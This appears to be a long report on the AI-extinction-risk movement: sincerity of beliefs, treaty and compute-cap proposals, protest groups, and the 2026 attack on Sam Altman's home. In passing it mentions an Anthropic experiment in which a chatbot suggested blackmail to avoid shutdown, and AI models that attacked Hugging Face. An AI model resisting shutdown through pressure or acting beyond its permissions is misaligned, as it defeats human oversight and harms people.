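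Having children is even harder to interpret. A parent with a P(doom) of 20% thinks a child has an 80% chance of avoiding that fate, and may think even a short life is worth living. Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, wrote in *Time* in 2023 about the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not get the chance to grow up. People can feel a belief strongly even when it gives them little reason to change their daily lives.

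Careers are more informative, because a job can affect AI directly and leaving one can be expensive. But a worried safety researcher might stay at an AI company to make its models safer or leave to speak freely. Suppose 60% of sincerely worried employees would stay, compared with 80% of those who only pretend to be worried. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague is sincere, learning that the colleague stayed should lower that estimate only to 43%.

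A gap between belief and action is usually weak evidence of insincerity. Sincere people often fail to act on their beliefs, as doctors who smoke do. People also find it easy to put off a sacrifice when they know it will hardly change the outcome. It would be stronger evidence if an executive warned the public about extinction but privately told colleagues that the idea was nonsense. Altman's email to Musk suggests instead that his private views matched his public warnings.

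### Do interest rates show what people believe?

In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, to infer what people expect from AI without relying on what they say. In *AGI and the EMH*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, they argued that people have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them enormously rich or to kill them. Such people would want to spend or borrow more now, which would raise real rates. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only about 1.5%, so the economists concluded that markets expected neither an AI boom nor extinction within 30 years.

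The test is good evidence that investors were not confident of a transformation, but it can't rule out that they took a moderate risk seriously. If investors think there is a 50% chance that in 30 years they will be dead or too rich to care about a bond's single payment, they should pay half as much for the bond as they otherwise would. That would raise its annual interest rate by more than 2 percentage points. A 20% chance would raise the rate by less than 1 point, which is easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

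One reply is that the market may be wrong. Few investors had studied AGI in 2023, and those who expected it could not easily correct the price. Someone who bets against 30-year bonds may lose money for years before being proved right, and can't collect winnings after an extinction. Chow and his co-authors answered part of this objection by arguing that anyone who disagrees with the market can borrow at its low rates and spend the money now. A member who is sure that the world will be unrecognisable by 2035 could take out a long fixed-rate mortgage. But lenders limit how much people can borrow, and a borrower who turned out to be wrong would have to repay it all.

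Expectations of AI could also make some people save more. Workers who think AI will take their jobs may want to own shares or property before their wages disappear. Their savings would push interest rates down, and an economist could mistake the low rates for a sign that people aren't concerned about AI.

By late 2025 the 30-year real rate had risen to about 2.5%. If AI were the only cause, an increase of that size would imply roughly a one-in-four chance of a boom or extinction within 30 years, but government borrowing is at least as plausible an explanation. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors had come to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely.

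Rising share prices can't answer the question, because investors would also pay a lot for AI companies that only sold useful software. A better test would be to repeat Andrews and Farboodi's study for November 2026, when METR published its report on Anthropic and several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

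## What remedies do they propose, and why did they turn to politics?

People who fear superintelligence have proposed remedies ranging from better engineering to a worldwide ban. The proposals differ mainly in who has to act.

| Remedy | Who must act | What they would do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design safe AI first | Researchers | Solve alignment before anyone builds AGI | A solution arriving in time |
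| Persuade developers | AI companies | Adopt safeguards or hold back models | Restraint surviving competition |
| Regulate | National governments | Require disclosure, tests or licences | Officials who can judge the risks |
| Pause | Leading companies, or their governments | Stop training stronger models for a set time | Everyone near the frontier stopping together |
| Ban | Legislatures | Outlaw superintelligence or the steps towards it | A definition that courts can apply |
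| Treaty | The United States, China and most other states | Cap training worldwide and inspect for cheating | Inspectors who can find hidden projects |

Several of these remedies can work together. For example, a treaty needs national laws to implement it, and many people who want a pause hope researchers will use the time to solve alignment.

### What people had proposed by 2014

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals available in 2014, when Kaj Sotala worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Many were technical, such as confining an AGI to a sealed computer or designing one that learns human values. Others were options for society, which could do nothing, fit AGIs into existing law and markets, regulate research, enhance human abilities to keep up with machines, or give up the technology.

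Some of these ideas were already political. Grant Wilson had proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate or suspend any line of research that experts decided raised a "reasonable level of concern". The essayist Gwern Branwen had pointed out that advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, which governments could easily find. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but later decided this could not work.

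Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation because they thought an arms race to build AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not think relinquishment was viable, since nobody had ever given up such a general-purpose technology for good. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had cited China, which renounced seafaring in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. These reversals show that relinquishment may not last forever, but even a one-century delay would satisfy most people who want more time for alignment.

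### Why politics seemed useless

LessWrong had a norm against political argument that goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. The essay compares political arguments to soldiers because people feel they must support every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other, so even careful thinkers stop weighing evidence. Yudkowsky advised anyone teaching people to reason to avoid current politics and use an example like Louis XVI instead. He also wrote that he was not asking people to be apolitical, so the norm can't fully explain why members stayed out of politics. It probably did leave them with little practice at it, even though they regularly discussed what a machine should do with the whole world.

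Many members also believed that nobody could slow AI down. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected their reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), shortly before the mood changed. They thought that if careful American companies slowed down, reckless ones elsewhere would win, that regulators were too ignorant to help, and that campaigning would turn AI researchers, many of whom were their friends, into enemies. Some expected any delay to postpone extinction by only a few years. Grace also suspected less respectable motives, such as the hope that AGI would arrive in time to save its supporters from old age, and a dislike of sounding like Luddites.

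Grace thought her colleagues were applying a double standard. They had spent 15 years on the extraordinarily ambitious project of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, but called it delusional to try to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have all avoided cloning humans, even though they signed no agreement.

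These examples refute the claim that nobody can resist a valuable technology. They are less useful as a guide to AI, which offers much quicker rewards. Cloning its best scientists would give a country no advantage for decades, but it can use better AI in a war within months.

Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would slow progress considerably, though she admitted she had little evidence. Several leaders have since said publicly that they fear a catastrophe, but their companies have continued to develop AI.

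### When is it a race?

A simple game in Grace's essay helps explain why. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Grace then supposes that building might also destroy everything, in which case both players lose ten units. The table shows the first player's average result.

| Choices | No risk of doom | 50% risk if anyone builds | Certain doom if anyone builds |
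|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first player builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no risk of doom, building is better whatever the rival does, and if doom is certain, refraining is always better. At a 50% risk, each player should copy the other, because building is better against a rival who builds (−6 instead of −10) and refraining is better against one who refrains (0 instead of −1).

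With these payoffs, a player should always build if the risk is below 45%, and many people's P(doom) is lower than that. But Grace chose the numbers only as an illustration, and the loss from extinction would surely be far more than ten times the cost of building the technology. If that loss were 100 units, two players who trusted each other could both refrain at any risk above about 8%, but two who distrusted each other would still both build at any risk below 90%. The distrustful players would need to be convinced of the danger and also have good evidence that the other had stopped, which treaty inspections are meant to provide.

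### The turn to governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay appeared. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. A week after the letter, *Time* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

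The one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May asked for much less. It said reducing the risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but named no remedy. This helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could sign it.

MIRI changed its strategy because of these events, after two decades of mostly technical work and community building. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main policy goal. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and the public had taken its warnings better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week, and Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened the discussion at a US Senate forum by asking the guests for their P(doom). If governments would not agree to a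 halt yet, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

In a note to the update, a MIRI colleague named Lisa disagreed, arguing that the institute could contribute more through research and should aim it at scientific advisers, regulators and the people who run the laboratories. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, their failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard.

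In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The following month, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it. Unlike the 2023 letter, it set no end date, so the prohibition could last for decades.

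MIRI does not want the halt on AI development to be permanent. In its 2024 update, it wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that people first enhance their own intelligence, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and that these smarter people then work on alignment. Politics has therefore become a much slower route to the transhumanist future that Yudkowsky wanted in 1996.

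### How a treaty would limit computing power

Treaty proposals developed quickly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with chips that report their own use to it. The most detailed and strictest version is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a full text for a coalition led by the United States and China.

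Their proposed treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, used to train a model. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use existing models.

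Inspectors can't see a calculation from outside, so the treaty would control the chips instead:

1. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them.
3. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 top chips (of the 2025 standard, costing about $500,000 in total) in a monitored building.
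4. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

The 16-chip limit leaves a small gap. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the monitored range and about two years to reach the banned one. Someone trying to cheat would therefore need many hidden groups of chips working together, which would be harder to conceal.

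Better methods would gradually make any fixed limit on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Aguirre would let the agency lower the cap, but the cap would eventually have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better methods. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

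The research ban is the least developed part of the plan. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might enforce the ban but deliberately leaves open which research it would cover. Counting human experts also becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before that happened. They warned that a later treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive. METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest this point may already have arrived.

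The treaty would also have to cover almost every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rule elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. If a state refused to join, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI project in other ways.

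### Bills and diplomacy in late 2026

No government has adopted anything close to this. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) mainly objects that the bill would outlaw existing systems. Any ban that takes effect before superintelligence exists has this difficulty, because it must prohibit something people can already recognise. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

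Anthropic has promoted a much milder bill. After Politico published the confidential draft in October, safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

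The dispute is partly about time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* had already criticised Amodei for wanting to start with laws that require only transparency, then use what they reveal to design stricter ones. He expected powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time for a second round of laws. Amodei answers that rigid rules written too early may become "safety theater". He could add that a modest law passed in 2026 is better than a strict one passed too late. That would be a fair defence of starting small, but it can't justify overriding state laws already in force.

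On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These aims are broad enough to attract governments that would reject a ban, but a country could meet all of them and still train more powerful models.

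### If coordination was hopeless, why is a treaty feasible?

Members who once thought it hopeless to ask a few companies to slow down now ask rival superpowers to inspect each other's data centres. This looks inconsistent, because they seem to have abandoned one task for a harder one.

MIRI says it turned to politics because circumstances changed. In its update, it wrote that policy work seems "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan seems even less likely to succeed. For example, someone in 2015 might have given technical research a 10% chance of preventing extinction and a treaty a 1% chance. If they now give research 1% and a treaty 3%, they should switch to politics even though they have become much less hopeful overall.

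Yudkowsky's earlier objection also fits the new plan better than it first appears. In a 2022 essay that Grace quotes, he argued that if the leading companies stopped, others would build AGI a few years later unless hardware and software both stopped advancing worldwide. He was arguing against voluntary restraint by a few companies. A treaty that caps training, tracks chips and bans research is an attempt to meet his condition.

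AI development has also become easier to inspect. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported fears that a country could develop AGI in secret with far less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon needs. But leading models turned out to require thousands of specialised chips from very few suppliers, so someone who thought a treaty unenforceable in 2014 had a good reason to reconsider by 2023.

But there was little evidence of political change when MIRI changed course. People may visit a web page out of curiosity, and senators who ask for a P(doom) may still vote against any limit. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect leaders who understood the danger to act. Leaders could understand the argument and still think the risk is 1%, or they could believe the risk is high but keep building because they distrust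 each other.

The old pessimism was also largely untested. Most of the arguments that impressed the public in 2023 had existed for a decade, but few members had tried them on voters or officials. ChatGPT made people more willing to listen, so an earlier campaign might have failed. Nobody can now tell how much of the change in public response came from new circumstances and how much from members finally campaigning.

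Short timelines make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to the full treaty in stages, as countries have usually done with arms control, but a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would leave little time for that. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also cites a suggestion that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a breakthrough that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone, and that AGI might then arrive before diplomats had finished negotiating.

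### Who should decide?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated their field. This approach combines transhumanism, longtermism and the aim of maximising total wellbeing. Few people hold these views, but those who do were deciding which dangers mattered and what to do about them. Cremer and Kemp thought this led the field to treat technological progress as unstoppable and to look for technical protection from it, when the public might prefer to slow or stop a dangerous technology. They also feared that warnings of extinction could justify surveillance and emergency powers. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic deliberation about risk.

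The probability of extinction does not depend on whether the group that discovers the danger is representative, as a defender could point out. But people must also decide how much risk to accept, and in return for what. The answer depends partly on whose lives count, as it did in Bostrom's two papers on delay, and expertise in AI does not settle whose lives should count.

Another reply is that voters may neglect future generations and people in other countries, who will also suffer if AI goes wrong. But a small group of researchers has no mandate from those people either. A more practical objection is that public deliberation takes months, and an escaped AI might leave only hours to respond. Citizens could still decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

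The turn to politics partly answers Cremer and Kemp, who thought the field had neglected the option of stopping a technology. Members now ask governments to do that, and the 2025 statement makes public support a condition for going ahead. But political control is not always democratic. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin with an Executive Council of just the United States and China, which they want to keep small so that it can act quickly. Smaller countries would have little power to change the rules.

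Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. The first aligned superintelligence, they say, might give between one and ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. Their belief that nobody is on track to align a superintelligence weakens this argument, since a misaligned one would give its owners no power. By their own estimates, then, the main reason to accept the treaty's threat to freedom must be the risk of extinction.

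### Preparing for failure

Most of these remedies are meant to stop a dangerous AI from existing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want more effort to go into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to transform society, but think it will do so only as fast as people and organisations change. They treat alignment as one of many defences and call resilience the most neglected.

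*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a reason to expect slow change. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this lead hospitals and other cautious institutions to adopt AI decades after its invention, which gives them time to prepare. But slow adoption is less reassuring about AI that acts without permission, such as the models that attacked Hugging Face, because it can harm institutions that haven't adopted it.

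In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies spend too little on shared systems for handling AI accidents because the company that pays bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits. Mengesha recommends borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning by having companies and governments agree in advance who will do what after an accident and set up a permanent body to coordinate.

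Scher and colleagues reply that resilience isn't enough, because defences may never catch up with engineered diseases and may catch up with cyberattacks too late. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for.

This is a strong reply if the danger is a machine that can outthink every defender. It is much weaker for accidents and misuse involving existing AI, where backups, vaccines and rehearsed emergency plans would help even if every treaty failed. A country can also improve its own resilience without waiting for the United States and China to agree. But the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues propose depends on reforming institutions, and if they are right about how slowly institutions change, it may also come late.

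## What happened when the concern became a public movement?

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, the best-known of the new protest groups, in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. The group took its name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI now has chapters in several countries and that the institute is its largest single funder.

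### Lawful protest and civil disobedience

PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Its members demonstrate, petition and lobby legislators, and the group forbids them to break the law. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation. She says she expelled two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to use civil disobedience. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which protested against OpenAI in San Francisco. Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from the company's premises.

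In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

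Other activists looked for something legal that was harder to ignore than a march. Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. He told Transformer (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*) that a short PauseAI protest he had attended was no way to put pressure on a company. His Stop the AI Race protest brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. The protesters asked chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else did too.

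The crowds have grown in London but not, so far, in San Francisco. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI UK's march on 21 November drew roughly 1,000, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026), though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports only "hundreds". In San Francisco, Torrez counted about two dozen people at a September rally (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). The rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, so its small size is poor evidence that support had fallen. A month later activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest calling for a freeze on rapid development and for action by Congress, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay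 Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

These numbers are small for a movement whose members think everyone's life is at stake. Elmore has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The communities recruited researchers for two decades, so it would be surprising if their members were inclined to protest.

### Paying for an audience

Some campaigners have found it easier to reach people through other creators than through their own channels. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that a single video ControlAI paid another creator to make with it received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. An episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that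 ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video and social media projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of what they published in that time was about AI's effects on society, which could mean lost jobs as well as extinction. Leading the Future, an opposing network of political committees funded by investors and AI executives, says it has raised $140 million, more than the institute's programme would spend in a century at its planned rate.

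View counts measure how many times people started a video, so they can't establish how many people it persuaded. Green himself was not persuaded, and says he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

Competition for viewers also affects what creators emphasise. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then reached 10 million views. The murder did come from Anthropic's paper, but the experimenters had made up the whole scenario, and someone who saw only the title could easily think that a chatbot had tried to kill a real person.

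### Allies with other complaints

Most people who object to AI have more ordinary reasons than extinction. In June 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that the opposition included trade unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists fighting data centres, and people who did not want federal law to override state law. In London, marchers interviewed at PauseAI UK's protest in November talked about superintelligence and human extinction. Two weeks later, at a march there held by a group called Pull the Plug, people carried banners against "dirty data centres" and a bookkeeper complained that people were losing jobs, farmland and water while the rich got richer.

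Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the AI-risk communities must join forces with these people. He told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with large groups of voters. He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that organised groups with many members will shape them. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants to approach the subject by "side roads", starting with parents' fears for their children and neighbours' objections to a data centre. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the organisation behind the Frame Fellowship, gives a moral reason as well. He grew up in India and doubts that a field with so few people like him will find solutions that benefit them.

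Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes a popular movement. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. He also expects a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints to stop focusing on extinction, and argues that the demands that attract a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, fears that passionate allies who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm the people who know it well, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

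The table illustrates Leicht's worry with concessions that a government or company might offer to each group.

| Who objects | To what | A concession that might satisfy them | Would it make extinction less likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | Losing their jobs | Guaranteed income or retraining | Hardly |
| Artists and writers | Companies using their work without consent | Payment and licences | Slightly, if it made training more expensive |
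| Parents | Chatbots that harm children | Age limits and stricter safeguards | Hardly |
| Neighbours of data centres | Noise, power and water use | Building somewhere else | No |
| People who fear extinction | Superintelligence | A halt to the most powerful systems | Yes, if it held |

Companies could therefore break up the coalition by satisfying its largest groups and carrying on. But McCoy would say that the complaints the table lists separately are really one, that a few unaccountable executives are making decisions for everyone else. A law that made those executives answer for the damage they cause could help all five groups. Politicians and commentators as different as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have endorsed a joint declaration that calls for accountability and for keeping humans in charge. They would be much less likely to all support a treaty capping computing power.

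Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the research group Social Change Lab, thinks the climate movement can hold so many factions because they share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. Opponents of AI have no such shared goal yet. PauseAI US tries to supply one by welcoming people whatever their reasons, as long as they support the group's proposed solutions. That condition protects the demand that matters most to people who fear extinction, but it excludes an illustrator who wants to be paid and doesn't mind if training continues.

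A broad coalition will also sound inconsistent, because some of its members think AI is a bubble and others think it will soon become smarter than any human. Opponents can easily present this disagreement as confusion.

### The attack of April 2026

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's property in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama threw the device, struck the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Villalobos also says that Moreno-Gama carried a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and advocated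 killing.

No trial of these allegations has been reported so far, and the law presumes Moreno-Gama innocent. The two federal charges, announced in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. California has brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. They carry sentences from 19 years to life, according to Pulso's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI se declara*.

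His public defender, Diamond Ward, said in April that he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him (PBS News, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst*, 2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. A judge then scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial (Rodríguez, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026).

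PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages on its public server in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. The group says he held no role and attended no events. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. KRDO reports that he had also talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

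Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

### Did the warnings lead to violence?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, a company that campaigners want to restrain, blamed "doomers". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longstanding critic of the movement, argued more carefully. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but thinks that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people who are looking for a purpose.

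That could be true of a particular person, but it is hard to establish from one case, especially when the defendant may have been psychotic. Very many people have heard the same warnings and harmed nobody. Transformer points out that decades of alarming climate messages have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. People also attack for other reasons. Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Someone has also opened fire on the home of a politician who supported a data centre.

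PauseAI argues that organised groups make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone with nobody to restrain them. Sun's comparison with factory automation supports this. In the twentieth century, unions could negotiate over new machines for their members, whereas most office workers today have nobody to do so. But if the allegations are true, the rules of two nonviolent groups did not restrain the suspect. Weiss-Blatt and PauseAI could both be right, since warnings might frighten many people and organisations might give most of them something peaceful to do. PauseAI also describes the suspect as a lone individual, which may be correct, but in June police were looking for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that a young woman had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout,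 which is weak evidence of an accomplice.

Campaigners can believe that a company is about to kill everyone and still consistently refuse to use force to stop it, because most of them also believe that murder is wrong. They also have good reason to think that killing an executive would not work, since others would continue the race and governments would be less willing to negotiate a treaty with a movement they associated with terrorism. A harsher critic might say that peaceful campaigners can't really believe what they say, but this charge of inconsistency fails as the one about pensions did.

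### The radical flank effect

Researchers call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates the radical flank effect. Radicals can help moderates by drawing attention to the problem or making moderate demands look reasonable by comparison, but they can also harm them if the public blames the whole movement for what a few people do.

Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing much more attention to the issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. This suggests that sit-down protests like Stop AI's might help their cause, but it is little evidence about the effects of firebombing. Rogers warns that violence can damage a whole movement's reputation. It's also debatable whether Moreno-Gama belongs to any flank, since he had no role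 in either group.

The clearest harm in the AI case was immediate. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and she had to answer questions about a man she had never worked with. Some members of Stop AI worried about being linked to him. Leicht had already warned that building a popular movement would expose respectable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". The Center for AI Safety had already faced a similar problem with Sherman. It parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

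There are also hints of the opposite effect. Many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack, but they seemed to enjoy seeing a billionaire in danger, and few people who disapprove comment on such posts. The movement continued after the attack. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September, and the London march in November was larger than the one in February. But AI models had attacked Hugging Face in July, which probably won more support for regulation than anything a protester did. An experiment could separate these causes by telling half of a random sample about the firebombing and then asking everyone what they think of PauseAI.

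### What the public believes

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* reported that pattern in all five surveys it compared. A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 asked about something closer to the communities' own fear, and 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

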